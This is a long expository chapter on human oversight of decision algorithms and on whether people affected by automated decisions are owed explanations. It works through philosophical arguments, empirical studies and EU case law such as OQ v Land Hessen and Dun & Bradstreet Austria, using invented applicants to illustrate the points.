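### Do oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable?

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring that a person oversee them. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made without any person, some tell reviewers that they are free to depart from the output, and others demand that a person's involvement be meaningful. Green's argument runs as follows:

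1. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence indicates that people mostly cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies nevertheless allow agencies to use flawed or controversial algorithms on the grounds that a person is in charge.
4. So they create a false sense of security, and they help agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility for harm.

The last step is related to the moral crumple zone, since the reviewer is the obvious person to blame. Green wants institutions to bear the burden instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency went ahead.

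The second premise is too strong as a general claim. Allegheny's workers did catch wrong scores, and the judge in Dane County did better than the formula. But the workers and the judge had relevant information of their own, and a policy that only requires a person to be present does not ensure this. Green's proposal would distinguish between these cases, because Allegheny could cite evidence that its reviewers help, while an office that gives its reviewers two minutes per file could not.

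Defenders of these rules also reply that agencies would otherwise automate decisions completely. Even a weak check may catch a few gross errors, and it gives Lena someone to telephone. Oversight can also serve purposes besides accuracy, since a caseworker can listen to Lena, treat her with some sympathy and take responsibility for the result. But caseworkers need time and authority to do these things too, so these benefits do not justify a rule that an agency can satisfy with just a signature.

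The third premise seems the hardest to answer. In the invented benefits office, even the good caseworker reduced mistakes only from 150 to 124. If 150 mistakes would be unacceptable in a fully automated system, her presence is a poor reason to accept the system. The office should decide whether to use it based on the 124 mistakes that remain, which it must measure to do so.

### Remedies and their measured effects

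A caseworker could record her own view of Lena's claim before the system reveals its score. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, in an experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. With these designs, people followed wrong recommendations less often than when they simply received a recommendation with an explanation. However, they least liked the designs that reduced these mistakes the most.

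*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with the help of a predictive system. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the system afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Deciding first therefore protects a reviewer's independence, but whether it improves accuracy depends on how good her own judgement is. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 19 participants.

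**Showing uncertainty.** In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a language model. When the model's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less and gave more correct answers. In an earlier experiment on predicting people's incomes, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people trust it at the right times but did not make their decisions more accurate. They suggest that people also need knowledge of their own to use when a prediction is doubtful. In the medical experiment, participants could look up the answer elsewhere. Similarly, when the model's confidence about Ana is low, knowing this helps a loan officer make a better decision only if the officer can find out more, for instance by asking for another document.

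**Auditing overrides.** Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that reviewers justify their overrides and that institutions monitor the combined decisions for bias. No trial described here has measured the effects of such audits. In a laboratory experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy, which suggests that audits could help. But if the benefits office examines only overrides, it will miss the 90 wrong outputs that its good caseworker accepted and give her a reason to accept more. It should also examine a random sample of the decisions in which she agreed with the system.

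An office can also slip test cases with known errors into reviewers' work, as some organisations do to keep their monitoring staff alert. The office can then measure how often reviewers notice mistakes without waiting years for outcomes. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are obvious typing mistakes, the office will learn little about whether caseworkers recognise an unfair pattern.

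**Sending only some cases to people.** The largest trial of this remedy was in breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every image. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report results for about 106,000 women in the MASAI trial. For half of the women, a system scored the images. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the others. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.0 under normal practice, and read 44% fewer images. The rate of false alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5%.

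A person still looked at every woman's images, so the trial does not show that low-risk cases can go without human review. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, the evidence is much stronger than for the other remedies, because the trial took place in ordinary clinical work and measured a result that matters to patients.

Ana's lender could adopt a version of this by automatically approving applicants with high scores and sending only doubtful cases to an officer. If that cut the officer's files from two hundred a day to forty, she would have twelve minutes for each instead of a little over two. She could then call Ana and ask about the late payment.

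The system's own score determines which cases get attention. A model that is confidently wrong about irregular earners would not mark Lena's claim as doubtful, so nobody would look at it. The office could reduce this risk by also sending reviewers a random sample of the remaining claims and by requiring a person to consider any claim before a suspension takes effect. A claimant who believes the system is wrong could also ask for a review, if she knows it was used and has some idea of what to dispute.

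## Whether affected people are owed an explanation

Claimants or applicants who want a review have to know what to dispute, and often they can learn this only if the institution explains its decision. Explaining may also help the institution, for instance by reducing the number of angry calls it receives. The claim that people are *owed* an explanation is stronger, because it means that an institution wrongs them if it refuses, even when refusing would save it money.

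An invented job applicant, Mira, will help to compare the arguments. She applies to be a shop assistant at a supermarket chain, which uses a predictive system to score applicants from 0 to 100 on an application form and a personality questionnaire. The system was trained on earlier recruits to predict whether someone would still work for the chain after a year. The chain interviews everyone who scores at least 60. Mira scores 54, and the chain emails her to say that it won't take her application further. She doesn't know that a system scored her, or that most of the points she lost were for eighteen months without a job, when she was caring for her father. Several other employers in her town use the same system.

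### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on *informed self-advocacy*, which is the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules. It has three parts. People need to be able to influence what the rules are, to plan so that they meet them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The argument is as follows:

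1. People have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives do, and has a tolerable cost.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy wherever they are subject to a hierarchical institution that they cannot realistically avoid.
3. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other information does, at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
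5. So such institutions owe people explanations.

The conclusion also applies to offices without computers. Vredenburgh's first example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is supposed to have committed. Another is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs because of it could not find anyone to tell them why.

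Vredenburgh thinks people need two kinds of explanation. A *normative explanation* states the rule and the main reasons for it. The chain might tell Mira that it prefers applicants who are likely to stay for a year, because training is expensive, and that it counts gaps in employment because recruits with long gaps have tended to leave sooner. A *causal explanation* states the rule and what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards. For example, recruits may stay longer if they live nearby. This is a claim about recruits in general and does not describe how the software arrived at 54, so it differs from the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed. Causal explanations give applicants less reason to game the system, because they direct applicants to real causes.

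One objection to the fourth premise is that applicants need only evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All of the employers used personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency. Most applicants do not have a lawyer in the family and would not know what to make of a "red". Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably won't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful.

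A simple explanation may leave out what matters, most people cannot follow a detailed one, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts who can help them use the explanation. Caseworkers in Indiana used to give this kind of help. After the state automated welfare decisions, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which document or signature was missing. An expert who advises many applicants can also notice patterns that no single applicant could see.

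Knowing the general rule is sometimes enough for people to find mistakes in their own cases. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, people could correct their debts without a personal explanation. But the method was simple, and people could compare its result with their own payslips. If the chain's software had mistakenly recorded Mira's gap as 36 months, she could not discover the error from a general rule and would have to see her own data.

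It is also unclear how far the right extends to hiring. Vredenburgh does not claim that employers must explain most of their decisions. One shop's refusal to hire someone usually matters less than a refusal of credit, so an employer might owe reasons only once there is evidence of unfairness, such as a suspicious pattern in whom it hires. That seems reasonable if Mira can try ten employers who judge applicants differently. But if they all use the same system, it can exclude her from most of the jobs in town, and the case for explaining it is much stronger.

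### Planning a life and understanding it

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, concentrates on people's ability to plan. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. To be autonomous, people must be able to shape their lives through deliberate action.
2. To do this, they need to know what influences the decisions that matter most to them.
3. An opaque system hides this from them.
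4. So using an opaque system for life-changing decisions undermines autonomy, even if the system is accurate and fair.

To separate this concern from others, Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1, which selects candidates for all government jobs. It chooses better than any team of people could, the public trusts it, and rejected candidates can have their applications reconsidered by other means. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who hopes to work for the government cannot tell whether to aim for higher grades or spend a year abroad.

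Only some causal information helps with this. An applicant should know if a university degree is almost always necessary. She does not need to know that a certain kind of Twitter name raises one narrow group's chances by 0.02 percent, and a list of the active parts of a neural network would be useless to her. Mira would want to know before she applied whether a recent reference or a short course could make up for her gap, so the chain could serve her better by publishing its criteria than by explaining its refusal.

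The second premise is too strong if it means that people must understand every important decision. People plan under uncertainty all the time, and someone with several good options can accept that one of them is unpredictable. The argument is most convincing for a system like GOV-1 that controls a person's whole career.

An explanation can give Mira some control even though she can't undo the time she spent caring for her father. Once she knows the reason for the decision, she could apply to employers that do not use the system. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, discusses a similar case, in which an insurer rejects someone's request because of an existing illness. Knowing the reason, that person can look for another insurer or vote for changes to the health system.

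The book *Algorithms and Autonomy* gives a further reason to explain decisions that people cannot change. In the chapter *What we informationally owe each other*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham distinguish two kinds of agency. *Practical agency* is the ability to act effectively according to one's values. *Cognitive agency* is the ability to form one's own beliefs and attitudes by evaluating the world and one's place in it. They argue that respect for autonomy requires respect for both, and that people can exercise neither without enough information. If Mira gets no explanation, she may misunderstand her refusal and conclude that she is no good with customers, or come to regret having looked after her father.

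This argument explains why a true answer can matter even when nothing can be done. But it would also apply to most refusals by human employers, and to many disappointments outside work. To justify a right to an explanation, supporters have to say which misunderstandings are serious enough to place a duty on someone else.

### Power and trust

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that explanations are owed to the public. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, and Taylor both summarise his argument, which has roughly these steps:

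1. Automated systems strengthen existing relations of power and create new ones.
2. People may exercise power over others only if they do so legitimately and with proper authority.
3. Those who authorise the power must be able to determine whether this is the case. Lazar calls this the *publicity requirement*.
4. They cannot determine it without explanations.
5. So those who govern by means of such systems owe the public explanations.

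This duty holds however good the results are. Even if a system distributed jobs perfectly, citizens would have no control over the power behind it. Danaher's argument about algocracy, discussed earlier, rests on a similar concern.

The argument clearly applies to a public employment office that uses a system to decide which jobseekers to put forward. It applies less clearly to a supermarket chain, which may not govern anyone and which Mira never authorised to do anything. A supplier whose software screens applicants for most employers in a town arguably has a kind of power over working life that the public should be able to examine. Even then, the argument would not entitle Mira to an explanation of her own refusal, because the public could judge whether the chain uses its power properly by examining its rules and results, perhaps with the help of inspectors or journalists.

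Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge's argument from trust fits private companies better. It begins with informed consent. When Mira ticks a box that lets the chain use her data, nobody can tell her everything the system will infer from it, so her agreement is incomplete. They suggest that consent to an incomplete agreement makes sense only as an assurance of trust, in which people make themselves vulnerable on the understanding that the company will answer to them later. If so, consent already includes a right to an explanation after the decision.

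This explains why telling people the criteria in advance may not be enough, which Vaassen's argument does not. But it depends on consent, and Mira had little choice about ticking the box if she wanted the job. It also doesn't cover people who never agreed to anything, such as someone whose data a company bought from a broker. A company might also earn trust in other ways, such as by letting an independent body inspect its system.

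### Whether the explanations can be had

Taylor doubts that institutions can supply what supporters of a right to explanation ask for. She accepts that people have good reasons to want explanations, which they can use to judge whether a decision is fair, pursue their own goals and detect wider social harm. But a right also places a burden on others, so its supporters must show that the benefits justify that burden.

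On Taylor's account, to explain a decision is to identify something that made a difference to it, at a level of detail that suits the purpose. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing. Knowing this may be enough to help her improve her chances. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know why the bank considers borrowing history. The bank might treat it as a sign of responsible borrowing or merely as a sign of wealth, and the second reason is harder to defend. To serve all the purposes people have, explanations must therefore sometimes include *reasons*, meaning the considerations that motivated and justified a decision.

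Taylor raises three difficulties:

- With complex systems, it may be impossible to identify reliably what made the difference.
- It may make no sense to ask software for its reasons. She compares this to asking a cloud why it rained on someone.
- Companies would have to accept far more scrutiny than anyone ever demanded of bank managers, so the benefits would have to be very large.

The first difficulty is real for some systems, but a right to an explanation can also limit which systems an institution may use. Vredenburgh argues that it does so for important decisions that impose harms or withhold what people are entitled to. An institution should not use a system for those decisions if nobody can explain it well enough for people to follow its rules. The chain could choose a readable model for its application forms, so it would be responsible if it chose a complex one that it couldn't explain.

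The second difficulty also seems weaker in Mira's case. The software has no reasons, but the managers who chose the target and accepted the gap as a feature presumably had some. Taylor replies that companies usually keep such reasons secret, but a right to explanation could require companies to disclose them. Perhaps the managers never thought about the gap and can only say that it improved the predictions. Mira would learn something from this too, and could object that the chain penalised her without asking why people with gaps leave.

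Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead of relying on explanations. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think or feel. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, whatever produced the pattern. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well this approach would protect individual autonomy.

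Suppose an audit of the chain finds that 20% of applicants with long gaps get an interview, compared with 50% of the others. As in Herbert's case, people can find the pattern by comparing many applicants, without any explanation of the software. But they would still disagree about whether the pattern is unfair until they knew why the chain counts gaps and whether its reason is good. Mira also can't learn anything about her own application from an audit, because if the chain recorded one person's dates wrongly, the mistake would barely change the totals.

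### Whether other protections would be enough

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue more directly against the right. They distinguish several versions of it, including a right to have a particular decision explained and a right to a general explanation of a whole system. They argue that each of the most plausible versions is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to secure the goods at stake than some alternative. They also think that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies, without good reason.

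For Mira, the alternative to an explanation might be a ban on questions about health, regular tests for discrimination, and a manager's review for any applicant who asks. Together, these might help more applicants than a letter of explanation would, because many people never read such letters and others are too busy or discouraged to respond.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one. How rare they are is partly an empirical question. If the chain receives 200,000 applications a year and 1% contain a mistake that only the applicant would recognise, that is 2,000 people. Rarity may also be the wrong test. Few defendants are innocent people whom only a lawyer could save, but every defendant should have a lawyer because nobody can identify those people in advance.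 A defender of the right could say the same about explanations, provided that giving them to everyone is not too expensive.

Other critics hold that an accurate system needs no explanation. Durán and Jongsma defend this view for medicine. They think doctors are justified in relying on a system if experts have built and tested it by reliable methods. Buijsman connects the view with the idea that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. By this standard, a trial is just if it usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent.

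Buijsman objects that a system's accuracy is different from the accuracy of the final decision, which people often make. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with a system's help. Recruiters given a system that was 85% accurate did worse overall than those given one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. This is good evidence that a more accurate system can lead to worse hiring, but the earlier experiments on reviewers suggest that explanations might not have helped.

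Buijsman therefore thinks that someone must be able to explain the final decision, but that an opaque system may support it in a limited role. For example, the chain could use such a system to check whether applications are complete, while a manager decides whom to interview. The manager could then explain her own reasons to Mira. But if the system recommends whom to reject and the manager usually agrees, any reasons she gives will probably leave out the main one.

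### Criteria that nobody can state in advance

Scott Robbins thinks that a demand for explainable learned models defeats itself. His argument can be put like this:

1. People want a decision explained so that they can check whether it was based on acceptable considerations.
2. To check this, they must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. If they know this, they can write a rule that uses those considerations, and they do not need a learned model.
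4. So wherever an explanation would be useful, the learned model is unnecessary.

The third premise leaves out the difference between knowing what should count and knowing how much. The chain's managers may be sure that they should consider experience and travel time but not health, and still need past data to find out how strongly travel time affects whether people stay. People can also recognise a bad consideration without having listed it beforehand. No doctor had written a rule that asthma must not lower the predicted risk from pneumonia, but when a readable model showed that it did, doctors saw at once that something was wrong.

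Robbins's argument is stronger when a model draws on a recorded interview or thousands of small details. Nobody could list all the acceptable considerations in advance, and it may be unclear even afterwards whether a particular pause or choice of words should count.

Cordasco and Véliz examine this kind of case in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026). They ask whether informed self-advocacy can support a general right, and answer that it cannot:

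1. An explanation helps people to advocate for themselves only if it is *reliable*, meaning that it tracks the truth, and *verifiable*, meaning that others can check it independently.
2. In some decisions, the criteria cannot be fixed in advance, and decision-makers have to discover them as they go.
3. In such decisions, reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy.
4. A general duty to give full explanations would therefore make these decisions systematically worse.
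5. So the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself justify a general right.

A committee choosing the head of a new research laboratory, for example, may recognise an outstanding candidate by a combination of qualities it had never thought to look for. If it had to justify its choice by criteria that anyone could check, it might rely on publication counts and choose someone worse. Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off between justifying a decision and making a good one in human decisions, and a similar one in AI systems.

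The argument is much weaker for Mira's job. The chain decided in advance that it wanted recruits who stay for a year, so nobody has to discover the criterion. Suppose 75 of every 100 recruits stay when the chain uses its complex model, and 70 stay when it uses a short published rule. If replacing a recruit costs 2,000 euros, the five extra replacements cost the chain 10,000 euros, or 100 euros per recruit hired. That may be a reasonable price for a rule that applicants can understand and check.

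Cordasco and Véliz also hold that institutions sometimes owe people full explanations for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. If Mira has evidence that the questionnaire screens out people with a mental illness, the chain may owe her a full explanation because of fairness, whatever one thinks about self-advocacy.

### Due consideration

All these arguments are about information that should reach the applicant or the public. David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl start instead with how the decision-maker treats the person. In outline, they argue:

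1. Someone who makes an important decision about a person owes her due consideration.
2. This involves an epistemic duty to assess the relevant facts properly, and a practical duty to decide on the basis of them.
3. A decision-maker who relies on an opaque system may be unable to fulfil these duties, because she cannot tell which facts the output reflects or how they bear on the decision.
4. So reliance on an opaque system can wrong the person, which is a weighty reason against using it.

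On this view, the chain may have wronged Mira before she opened the email, because nobody there considered whether her eighteen months of caring for a parent had any bearing on how long she would stay in a job. A good explanation afterwards would not put this right, just as a teacher who marks essays without reading them cannot make up for it by explaining how he chose the marks. This would be so even if Mira never asked for an explanation or her score happened to be correct.

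A decision-maker could also satisfy the duty without giving any explanation. Suppose a manager reads Mira's form, thinks carefully about the gap and her experience, and prefers other applicants. Mira has received due consideration even if the email gives no reasons. Opacity to the applicant and opacity to the decision-maker are therefore separate problems. A secret formula that the chain's managers understand is opaque only to applicants. A neural network that nobody understands would still be opaque to the managers even if the chain published it.

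An obvious objection is that a chain with 200,000 applicants a year cannot think about each of them. Its managers could still consider types of case when they design the system, for instance by deciding how to treat gaps due to illness or care. This would give Mira some consideration, though less than she would get from a person who read her form. It is also doubtful that applicants are always owed individual consideration. If 500 equally qualified people applied for one job, the chain could fairly draw lots without weighing their individual merits. A defender of individual consideration could answer that a lottery treats the applicants as equals because no relevant facts distinguish them, whereas the system distinguishes between applicants on grounds that nobody has assessed.

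Decision-makers also rely on instruments they do not understand. A doctor can use a blood test without knowing its chemistry and still consider her patient. But she knows what the test measures and how that bears on the illness. To be in a similar position, Mira's manager would have to know that the score estimates how long recruits stay, and also know how often it is wrong and which relevant facts it leaves out. A warning that the score ignores the reason for a gap might be enough to make her ask Mira about it.

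### The double standard

If the chain had employed a recruiter to read applications, Mira might have fared no better. He could have disliked her photograph and told her that she lacked experience. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque software apply a double standard:

1. People often do not know the real causes of their decisions, and make up plausible reasons afterwards.
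2. Others generally accept these reasons as an adequate explanation.
3. It is inconsistent to demand more of software than of people.
4. So it is enough for software to come with explanations of the same kind, even if they leave out most of what happened inside it.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment often cited to support the first premise. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

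Peters replies that giving a reason also affects what people do later. When participants in follow-up studies chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a study of political opinions, participants received false feedback about how they had rated a policy statement. Many accepted the altered rating as their own, and the change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it. A recruiter who says that he rejected Mira for lack of experience therefore commits himself. If he hires someone with even less experience the next day, his colleagues can accuse him of inconsistency. He has a motive to avoid this, so over time he can come to act on the reason he gave.

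Software that explains an opaque model does not change the model. Suppose a model predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, and a separate program attributes its predictions to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data. The explanation will remain wrong until someone finds and corrects the error.

Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones, and notes that no study has compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. The experiments also studied situations quite different from hiring. Even if the recruiter later acted consistently with his explanation, it could still be false about Mira. If he rejected her out of dislike but blamed the gap in her employment, he might then adopt that bad excuse as a rule and reject the next carer for having a gap, which would make his explanation true only of the later applicant.

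A recruiter can use self-control to keep to the reasons he gives, and an organisation can change its software to match the reasons it gives. If the chain tells Mira that it does not count time spent caring for relatives, it can change the model to make this true and then test whether the change worked. The explanation is useful as a promise if somebody has to keep it. This is an argument for requiring explanations from organisations whether they use recruiters or software, since a recruiter who never gives a reason does not commit himself to anything.

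The dispute therefore weakens the case for the right less than it first seems to. Vredenburgh's argument already covers human institutions, and Vaassen says a committee with secret criteria threatens autonomy just as GOV-1 does. Software may also warrant stricter treatment because of its reach. Applicants who face a prejudiced recruiter at one shop can try another, but a supplier's mistake affects Mira at every employer that uses the system.

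### What makes a public explanation good

Suppose the chain decides to explain itself. It might publish a notice like this one:

> We interview applicants who score 60 or more. The score estimates whether a new recruit will stay for a year, because replacing one costs us about 2,000 euros. Long gaps in employment lower the score. Of recruits with a gap of more than a year, 40% left within twelve months, compared with 30% of the others. We have not checked whether this is also true of people who took the time off to care for a relative.

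In response to this notice, Mira could point out that 60% of recruits with long gaps stayed, and that her reason for stopping work no longer applies. She could also apply to an employer that does not use the score. A carers' organisation could ask the chain to make the missing check, which would help people who never complained.

The notice is useful largely because it gives the chain's reasons. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale, and that transparency about the system is not enough. A full description of the questionnaire's scoring would be longer than the notice and would not tell Mira why the chain cares about gaps.

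The notice also admits what the chain does not know. An institution that chooses its own explanations will be tempted to leave such admissions out. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) warns of this kind of manipulation in explanations that tell people how to get a better result. The chain could truthfully advise Mira to take a course in customer service and never mention the gap. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think explanations should aim at understanding instead.

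Others must be able to check the figures. If the chain invented the 40%, the notice would be worse than no notice, because Mira would plan around it. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people cannot meaningfully contest a decision if they receive an explanation without access to the evidence. The chain could let an independent expert examine its personnel records, since giving them to every applicant would violate its employees' privacy.

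Buijsman points out that information about a system's goals, accuracy and biases lets people object to the system as a whole, but is of little help in challenging the reasoning in a single case. Besides a public notice, Mira would need to see the data the chain holds on her and to learn that the gap brought her below 60. Vredenburgh notes, in discussing refused benefits, that an explanation alone is not enough to overturn a decision. Someone at the chain must also have a duty to consider Mira's reply and the power to change the result.

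## Contesting decisions and holding institutions to account

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required some institutions to listen to people like Ana and Mira and to reconsider their decisions. Suppose Ana's lender refuses her without anyone looking at her file, and she decides to contest the refusal.

### What Ana can demand from the lender

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Ana's case qualifies. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an institution can violate it even if the person affected never invokes the right.

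The prohibition has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- A law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Ana's lender would probably rely on the first. If it does, it must at least let her ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. It must do the same if it relies on consent. A benefits office like Lena's would need a law authorising its decisions, and the Court held that such a law must include the same three rights. The law must also require appropriate statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

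Ana can also ask which data the lender holds about her. This may be her most useful right, because it would let her find the late payment that was the bank's mistake and have it corrected. If the record is accurate, she needs to know how the lender used it. The GDPR therefore entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, though lawyers argued for years about what that phrase means.

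None of these rights guarantees her a loan. An officer may reconsider her case and refuse her again, and Article 22 does not specify where the lender must set its threshold.

### When a score is already a decision

If the lender buys its scores from a credit agency, each company can refer Ana to the other. A German woman, called OQ in the court papers, ran into this problem. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

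The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. As for the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

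The Court also considered a narrower reading, under which SCHUFA would owe OQ no information about the logic because it had made no decision. The bank might owe her the information, but would generally not have it. People could lose their protection only because two companies had divided the work between them.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out an important limit of the ruling, which treats the score as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. If a bank often lends to people with low scores because of other things it knows about them, the agency's calculation may not count as a decision. The Court did not say how often a bank must follow a score, so lawyers will need evidence about what loan officers do, which few institutions collect.

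The ruling's implications are less certain for a lender that calculates its own scores and has an officer approve them, because the Court was concerned with a gap between two companies and here there is only one. But if Ana's officer clears two hundred files a day and rarely departs from the score, the lender will struggle to argue that the officer makes the decisions.

OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The case then went back to Wiesbaden, where the judges seriously doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A right that takes years to enforce does little for someone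 who needs a loan this month, though later applicants benefit from the precedent.

### What the explanation must contain

In the second major case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing 10 euros a month, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her finances as too weak. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly. The company had told CK little more than that it gave certain facts about her equal weight.

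That judgment was final, but CK still got no explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had provided nothing new. CK sued again, and the second court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. There were also signs that the company had given her false information. It had told her that her credit standing was very good, but the real assessment had made her look unable to pay 10 euros a month.

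The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled that people in this position have a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The Court set out what this involves:

- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
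- The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used.
- The company cannot excuse itself by saying that the system is too complex to explain.
- For a credit profile, it may be enough to say how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

The last point describes a counterfactual explanation. Ana's lender could write that it used her income, her savings and her one late payment, that she scored 450 and needed 500, and that savings of 8,000 euros would have been enough. This might well satisfy the Court, because the right covers how the system reached its result, not whether the rule behind it is sound.

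The word "actually" also matters, because a company could give a pleasant explanation of a calculation that it did not use. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference between the result it gave CK and the assessment that led to her refusal. The expert had gone further and wanted the company to disclose its formula and the value it gave CK for each factor. He also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the formula and values. The Court did not make this list a minimum requirement.

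### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against that of the person requesting access and decides how much that person may see.

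This is a sensible answer to part of the problem with secret formulas. An authority with the documents could check a lender's claims that its formula is valuable and that its letter describes the formula truthfully, which Ana could not do. The company also no longer decides what it may withhold. But the authority needs technical staff and enough time, and somebody has to bring the case to it.

### A regulator's view of opaque models

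In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidelines that turn these judgments into practical advice. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two explanations that an institution must provide. The *general explanation* goes to everyone, usually before the decision, and covers the kinds of data the institution may use and how much each factor counts overall. The *specific explanation* goes to a person who asks for it and covers their data, how much each factor counted in their case, intermediate results such as scores, and how all this led to the decision.

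An institution should therefore tell Ana before she applies that savings count, while she can still do something about them. It has a month to answer a request for the specific explanation, or up to three if the matter is complicated. It should also avoid words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found too vague, so it should not write that a late payment "may have affected" Ana's score.

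PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) recounts one of the draft's examples, in which a lender automatically rejected a Finnish man's loan application. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. This counterfactual explanation revealed the discrimination to him. He was lucky that it mentioned sex and mother tongue, since a counterfactual explanation can omit such features and still be true.

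The authority divides models into three groups by how easily they can be explained. It regards short lists of rules, small decision trees and small regression formulas as easy to explain. Tools such as SHAP and counterfactuals can sometimes make larger models clear enough, though the authority warns that these tools may need additional information. It knows of no adequate technique for models that remain opaque, such as large neural networks. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations that use such models for automated decisions are unlikely to meet their legal duty. An institution therefore has to find out whether it can explain a model before it starts using it.

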